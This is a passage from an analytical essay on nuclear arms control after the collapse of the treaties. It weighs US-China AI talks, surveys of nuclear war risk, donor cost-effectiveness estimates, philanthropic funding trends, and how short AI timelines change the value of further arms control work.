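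**Countries outside the treaty.** The INF Treaty bound two countries while others built the missiles it banned. A deal on AI between the United States and China might hold up better for a while, because those two countries produce the strongest models. Others could not easily get ahead of them, since a handful of companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and elsewhere control the supply of advanced chips. But once a developer publishes a powerful model, anyone can download it. In May 2026 Bessent promised a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. Such a protocol would be very hard to enforce for published models.

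Russia and China have both tied nuclear arms control to other disputes. Russia linked inspections to the war in Ukraine, and China linked talks to US arms sales to Taiwan. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing faces a dispute over the technology itself, because Washington is trying to deny China the chips that AI depends on. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

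Yet Xi met Trump and promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted there, thinks Beijing needs Trump's friendship to stop further controls. If she is right, the chip dispute gives China a reason to keep talking for now, but China could stop if the controls keep coming anyway.

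New START inspections stopped years before the treaty's limits expired. American officials could still judge that Russia had made no large breach, because satellites can detect silos and submarines. Satellites can also detect a large data centre from its buildings and power supply, but they cannot show what its chips are calculating. If inspections under an AI treaty stopped, officials would therefore have much less evidence of whether the other side was complying.

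This is an argument for including several kinds of checking from the start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Some of the technology does not exist yet. A host government could also disconnect the devices in a crisis as easily as it could turn inspectors away, though the other side would notice at once.

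### Whether AI talks help or hinder nuclear ones

There is one good example of AI creating an opportunity for nuclear diplomacy. China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States in July 2024. Four months later, when a formal negotiation on the weapons themselves was not possible, Xi agreed with Biden on human control of nuclear weapons. China probably accepted the subject because it did not affect the size of its arsenal or reveal anything about it.

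The incident channel could do something similar. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an AI incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. A channel built for this would also carry nuclear warnings, and the United States and China have barely any other agreements for reducing nuclear risk. The military crisis-communications memorandum they promised in September would help for the same reason.

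AI could also push nuclear weapons off the diplomatic agenda. Leaders have little time, and a friendly announcement about AI lets them claim progress while China fills its silos with missiles and Washington considers adding warheads. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results on AI might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could bear. If so, any concession the two governments make on AI leaves less room for concessions on other issues, including nuclear weapons.

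So far there is little sign that AI talks are crowding out nuclear talks. No nuclear negotiations existed for them to displace. Bessent, the most visible American official on the AI dialogue, runs the Treasury, which has never led nuclear talks, and nuclear weapons were on the agenda at Shenzhen because Trump insisted. The danger would be greater if both sets of talks became serious, because Beijing could then offer progress on AI to avoid discussing warheads, or demand looser chip controls in exchange for discussing either.

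## Forecasts and estimates of what more arms control work is worth

Anyone deciding whether to fund arms control work, or to spend a career on it, has to guess how likely a nuclear war is, how much safer a new treaty would make the world, and whether another million dollars would help bring about such a treaty. Several groups have published their guesses as numbers. The estimates differ enormously, but putting them in numbers makes it possible to see which assumptions cause the disagreements.

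### What experts and forecasters predict

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of nuclear experts' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran it with Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. Between March and August 2024, 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people who had beaten intelligence analysts in forecasting tournaments, answered a questionnaire about risks. Nearly all then answered a second one about policies. The median participant spent nine hours on the two.

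The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, while 401 members of the public gave a median of 10 per cent. Over 21 years, the expert and superforecaster medians are equivalent to about 0.24 and 0.05 per cent a year. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter answering 1 per cent or less and another quarter 18.5 per cent or more.

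Participants also estimated how particular events before 2030 would change their forecasts. The median expert would triple their estimate of the risk after fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people, and more than double it after a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Many other events, including missile submarines becoming easier to detect, would not change the median participant's forecast. The submarine result is surprising because those submarines do more than any other weapon to guarantee retaliation.

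The experts and superforecasters all assessed the same six policies: a test ban that all nuclear powers ratify, an end to making material for warheads, reviews of how weapons might go off by mistake, a secure crisis network for leaders, an end to the American president's power to launch alone, and limits on risky AI in nuclear command systems. None of the six caps the number of weapons. The median expert thought all six together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42 per cent.

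Smaller groups of experts assessed measures for particular rivalries, including a treaty to succeed New START. The table gives their median answers. The last column assumes that a non-profit receives $500 million to get the measure adopted.

| Measure | Experts answering | Cut in risk | Chance of adoption | Chance with $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor to New START | 25 | 20% | 20% | 25% |
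| Regular high-level US–China nuclear dialogue | 10 | 25% | 45% | 55% |
| Limits on risky AI in nuclear command | About 100 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Test ban ratified by all nuclear powers | About 100 | 10% | 6.5% | 10% |
| End to making material for warheads | About 100 | 9% | 5% | 6.5% |

Williams and colleagues told participants to count only the effects of a treaty itself and ignore the better relations it might reflect. That instruction is sensible because governments often sign limits after relations have improved, but it is hard to follow.

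The experts estimated the chances of adoption within about three years, or by the middle of 2027. They gave a successor to New START a 20 per cent chance, which now looks too high because Washington and Moscow are not negotiating. This is only weak evidence against their estimate, since events with a 20 per cent chance fail to happen four times in five.

Williams and colleagues warn against using their survey results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because very large wars probably account for much of the value of prevention and the survey covered only whether deaths would pass 10 million. Based on the survey answers, $500 million would raise the chance of a treaty by five percentage points, and the treaty would remove a fifth of a 5 per cent risk. The spending would therefore reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points. If the war would have killed 10 million people, that saves 5,000 lives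 on average, at $100,000 each. If it would have killed a billion, the cost falls to $1,000 each.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next one to six months. There is little evidence that anyone can forecast rare political events twenty years ahead.

The historical record does not help much either. If the risk of a nuclear attack had been 0.3 per cent a year since 1945, the chance of 81 years without one would have been 78 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would have been 44 per cent, and at 3 per cent only 8 per cent. The absence of an attack is therefore decent evidence against a risk as high as 3 per cent, but it barely distinguishes 0.3 from 1 per cent, and preventing a war would be worth roughly three times as much at the higher of those two rates. The record may also be too reassuring, because, as Ruhl (2023) points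 out in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a civilisation destroyed by nuclear war would not be around to count it. He thinks this matters less because many nuclear wars would leave survivors.

Forecasters with excellent records can also disagree widely about the same event. In March 2022, eight of them estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London in the next month. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that their answers ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion. An ordinary average of numbers like these depends almost entirely on the highest one.

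Later that year, forecasters disagreed less about whether Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within 12 months. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper on AI that considers whether a war might delay its development, cites two of their estimates. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, put the chance at 16 per cent in October, and the forecasting company Good Judgment put it at 5 per cent in November. Russia did not detonate one, but this only slightly favours Good Judgment's forecast, because both had considered that outcome likely, Good Judgment at 95 per cent and Samotsvety at 84 per cent.

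The 2024 survey also has weaknesses. Few of its experts came from Russia, China or the Koreas, and most worked at universities and think tanks rather than in government. The policies tended towards restraint, although some experts think larger arsenals would deter war better. Experts with longer careers expected less from the policies, which might be because they had better judgement or because they had grown discouraged.

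The survey is probably more reliable on what share of the risk the six measures would remove than on how large the risk is. Experts and superforecasters differed fivefold on the size of the risk but gave similar answers about the share. They could still both be wrong about the share, since nobody will ever observe it.

### Three assessments for donors

The most enthusiastic estimate came from CEARCH, a group that looks for promising causes for donors. In CEARCH's *Shallow report on nuclear war arsenal limitation*, lobbying for smaller arsenals does about 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the top charities of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. The calculation has four main steps:

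1. Each year there is a 0.6 per cent chance of a nuclear war, which would kill 3.22 billion people on average.
2. The benefit of an agreement is worth 52 years of protection, after a discount of 2 per cent a year for the chance that the agreement collapses.
3. Holding the United States, Russia and China to about 350 weapons each would remove 48 per cent of the expected harm.
4. A campaign costing $17.6 million has a 1.5 per cent chance of persuading all three.

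The last step is by far the least reliable. CEARCH averaged two estimates of the campaign's chance of success. It based the first, 17 per cent, on past efforts to control weapons. It got the second, 0.0000021 per cent, by multiplying the separate chances of persuading Washington, Moscow and Beijing. CEARCH gave the second estimate about ten times as much weight, but the average was still 1.5 per cent because the first estimate was so much larger.

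Readers of the report suggested a geometric average, which multiplies the estimates together and often suits numbers of very different sizes. With that change, lobbying does only 3 per cent as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. The estimate falls by a factor of nearly 170,000, although the two underlying guesses stay the same.

Both guesses are also doubtful. Past negotiations make success look more likely than it is, as CEARCH acknowledged, because governments usually start talks only when the politics look favourable. The very low guess is probably too pessimistic, because each government would be more likely to accept limits if the other two did.

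The first step depends on disputed climate science. Famine accounts for 97 per cent of the estimated 3.22 billion deaths, on the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Without the famine, about 100 million people would die. According to *Nuclear weapons*, a guide from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, one group of researchers predicts that a war with 100 weapons of about Hiroshima's size would cause cooling of 1 to 2°C, while a team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, predicts at most 0.5°C.

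The collapse of the treaties affects the second step. A benefit that shrinks by 2 per cent a year is worth about 50 years of full protection (1 ÷ 0.02). If the last two decades are a better guide and the benefit shrinks by 5 per cent a year, it is worth only 20 years.

CEARCH spent one week on the report. Its researcher later wrote that the group had dropped the idea, partly because the estimate would probably fall, perhaps a hundredfold. CEARCH now prefers policies to keep people fed after a nuclear war. The estimate was also for cuts to 350 weapons each, far below any warhead limit in a treaty between Washington and Moscow, so it is of little use for judging the value of another cap near 1,550 deployed warheads.

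Ruhl wrote his guide for Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. He combines earlier estimates into a risk of nuclear war of about 1 per cent a year, but also cites a range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, and relies more on an argument about how large a war could become. If nuclear winter is real, going from one Hiroshima-sized explosion to 100 could multiply the deaths by 1,000. He therefore argues that donors should concentrate on the largest wars and on work that few others fund, so he favours research on how to stop a nuclear war from growing after the first weapon explodes. His argument also partly supports limits on arsenals, since fewer deployed warheads make the worst war smaller. But a war fought within New START's limits could still kill an enormous number of people.

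80,000 Hours recommends nuclear work but ranks it below its highest priorities. It puts the chance of some nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20 to 50 per cent, and the chance that nuclear war permanently ruins humanity's future at about 0.01 per cent. It also estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that a nuclear war will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The ranking is based mainly on the 0.01 per cent estimate, because the organisation gives great weight to the very long term. A donor who cares mainly about people now alive could accept all of these estimates and still rank nuclear work first.

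### Funding before and after the MacArthur Foundation's exit

All three assessments depend on how much money the field already has, since the first few million dollars usually pay for the best projects. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of nuclear work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field after a final $30 million of grants. The foundation had given $104 million to 87 groups since 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. Its board no longer saw a "line of sight" to its goal of ending the production of weapons-usable material and eliminating stockpiles by 2025. The board was judging only that very ambitious goal, and still thought its grants had done good elsewhere. The association received some of the money, so it is not neutral, but the stated goal makes its account believable.

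Ruhl calculates that MacArthur gave about $15 million of the $47 million that philanthropists spent each year, so its exit would cut funding by 32 per cent. Toma (2022), writing for an association of peace and security funders, expected a gap of only about $5 million a year because new donors were arriving. Some of that new money disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder's charitable fund collapsed in late 2022.

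Funding had also begun to fall before MacArthur announced its exit. The forecasting page *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists totals of $83.7 million for 2018, $49.8 million for 2019 and $33.5 million for 2020. Yearly totals can jump when foundations award several years' money at once, so the 2018 figure may exaggerate the decline.

Funders have since tried to rebuild. In April 2025, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment, started a joint fund with other donors, worth up to $10.2 million (Carnegie Corporation 2025). Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists $5.44 million in grants for 12 projects, chosen from nearly 500 applications. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the value of the promising proposals at more than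 $68 million, so the first grants covered about 8 per cent of that amount.

On the same day, Carnegie Corporation (2026) announced $8.2 million for 20 organisations. About $3 million of that was its share of the joint grants, so the two announcements together came to roughly $10.7 million. Little of it was for negotiated limits. Only two of the 12 joint grants mention arms control in their titles, and they total $1.04 million. One is on crisis channels and the other is on checking for nuclear weapons in space.

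80,000 Hours guesses that the useful part of government spending is worth about $1 billion a year, compared with about $30 million from philanthropists. Government spending makes the field look less neglected, but officials cannot easily use public money to criticise their own government's policy or draft treaties that it opposes.

### A simple model of marginal value

The value of more arms control work can be written as a product of three terms:

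*value = risk over the period × share of the risk that a treaty removes × rise in the treaty's chance from extra effort*

As an illustration, suppose the risk of a large nuclear war is 0.3 per cent a year, close to the 0.35 per cent that forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* gave for a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022. Suppose also that a treaty would remove a tenth of that risk, and that extra effort would raise the chance of getting the treaty by one percentage point.

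| Period | Risk over the period | Reduction in risk from the extra effort | Lives saved on average if the war would kill a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5% | 0.0015 percentage points | 15,000 |
| 30 years | 8.6% | 0.0086 percentage points | 86,000 |

Respondents to the 2024 survey estimated that $500 million would raise the chance of a successor to New START by five percentage points, an average of one point per $100 million. Philanthropies take about three years to spend $100 million on all nuclear issues. The first dollars probably add more than the average, but a $5 million grant round might add only a small fraction of a point.

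The end of the treaties and the early arrival of transformative AI affect each term differently:

| Term | Collapse of the treaties | Transformative AI soon |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over the period | Probably higher each year | Fewer years to count, but perhaps more risk in each |
| Share a treaty removes | Higher if it restores lost limits and inspections; lower if it would soon collapse too | Lower if AI makes the limits obsolete |
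| Rise in the treaty's chance | Lower if governments will not bargain; higher if few people are ready when they will | Lower if AI takes up leaders' attention; higher if it frightens them into talks |

The collapse's effect on the value of extra work depends most on the third term, because that term can vary far more than the others. Suppose the collapse raised the yearly risk from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. Extra work would then be worth more than before if it kept more than three-quarters of its former effect on the treaty's chance. But if that effect fell from one percentage point to a hundredth of a point, no believable rise in risk would make up for it.

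### Whether the collapse lowers or raises the value

**One argument for a lower estimate is that little can be won.** The United States wants China's weapons included, China has said the United States and Russia should cut first, and Russia wants limits on missile defence and a broader political settlement. None of them is refusing because it lacks a good proposal. Even at the time of MacArthur's exit, Krepon wrote in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that the "geometry of arms control has never been harder". If the people who decide have made up their minds, more workshops and reports will leave the third term close to zero.

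Governments can change their minds within a few years. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. Estimates of what today's work is worth should therefore consider how much it raises the chance of a treaty at any time while the work is still useful. That chance could be reasonable even if no treaty is signed under the present leaders. Michael Krepon thought the MacArthur Foundation had chosen a bad time to leave the nuclear field.

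**Additional arms control work has a higher value because there is more risk, fewer people work in the field and an opening could come suddenly.** The nuclear powers no longer have limits and inspections, and the field has lost about a third of its funding, so good projects go unfunded. Openings can also come and go quickly. In 1991 a few American officials drew up the largest nuclear cuts of the era in a hurry. Longview Philanthropy funds research now so that proposals will be "on the shelf" when the next chance comes. Ruhl cites Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American programme that helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, as a case where donors drew attention to a problem early and government budgets then paid for the solution. The risk dialogue that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised in November 2026 could be another opening.

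But a field can be short of money because donors have correctly concluded that it is not achieving much. The story of 1991 is also mixed evidence, since government officials wrote the plan and needed little outside help. And the added danger may come less from the missing limits than from the hostility that ended them. In the survey, fighting between Russia and the United States tripled the median expert's forecast, and a cap on deployed warheads would not by itself prevent such fighting. If a successor to New START cut the risk by 20 per cent, as the experts estimated, it would still be well worth having, but most of the risk would remain.

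The case for a higher value is more convincing for small amounts of money than for large ones. Keeping a few dozen people who know how to draft and verify a treaty costs a few million dollars a year, and replacing them would take much longer than an opportunity to negotiate is likely to last. It is harder to see what $500 million would buy while the three governments disagree about who should take part in negotiations.

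### Whether transformative AI soon lowers or raises it

Short AI timelines could lower the value of arms control work, because they leave less time for benefits and make other work more urgent. If transformative AI arrives in five years and changes military power so much that old limits no longer matter, a treaty has five years to do good instead of 30. In the model, that cuts its value by five-sixths. The loss is greater if negotiation and ratification take three years, because the treaty would then be in force for only two years, over which the total risk is about 0.6 per cent. The model also leaves out other uses of the money. 80,000 Hours considers AI risk more neglected than nuclear risk, and someone who expects transformative AI soon has a strong reason to work on AI first.

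This argument assumes that the arrival of AI would end the nuclear danger or make treaties useless, but it might do neither. If the United States and Russia still point missiles at each other in 2045, the later years of a treaty's protection will matter too. Thirty years is also a generous comparison, since New START lasted only 15 years even with its extension. Over 15 years the risk in the model is 4.4 per cent, so a five-year limit cuts the value of a similar treaty by two-thirds rather than five-sixths. Some people also cannot switch fields easily, and a specialist in counting warheads may do more good by staying in arms control than by starting again in AI.

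**The risk of a ruinous war during the AI transition raises the value of arms control work.** A government that expected its rival to gain a permanent lead through AI might attack while it still could, so the next few years could be much more dangerous than average. A war would also destroy the cooperation that safe development of AI may need. 80,000 Hours warns that if AI soon made the values of the leading powers permanent, a war that brought worse governments to power could do lasting harm.

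In the model, five years would matter as much as 30 ordinary ones if the yearly risk rose from 0.3 to about 1.8 per cent. A smaller rise would be enough if a war in those years also did more damage than a war at another time. Both conditions are guesses, though not absurd ones. 80,000 Hours itself thinks AI is very unlikely to fix values in place for extremely long periods. It also notes that a war might slow technology and leave more time to deal with new threats.

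Even if the danger is that great, a cap on warheads may be the wrong tool for it. A treaty that takes three years to negotiate would come too late for most of a five-year emergency, and the number of deployed warheads has little to do with a government's fear of losing an AI race. Limits on AI in nuclear command systems, which are also a form of arms control, address the transition more directly. The median expert in the 2024 survey thought these limits would cut the risk by 20 per cent, the same as a successor to New START, and that $500 million would raise their chance of adoption by ten percentage points, compared with five for the treaty. On those figures, spending the money on the limits would reduce the risk by twice as much. Superforecasters expected the limits to cut the risk by only 7 per cent and the money to raise their chance of adoption by only three points.
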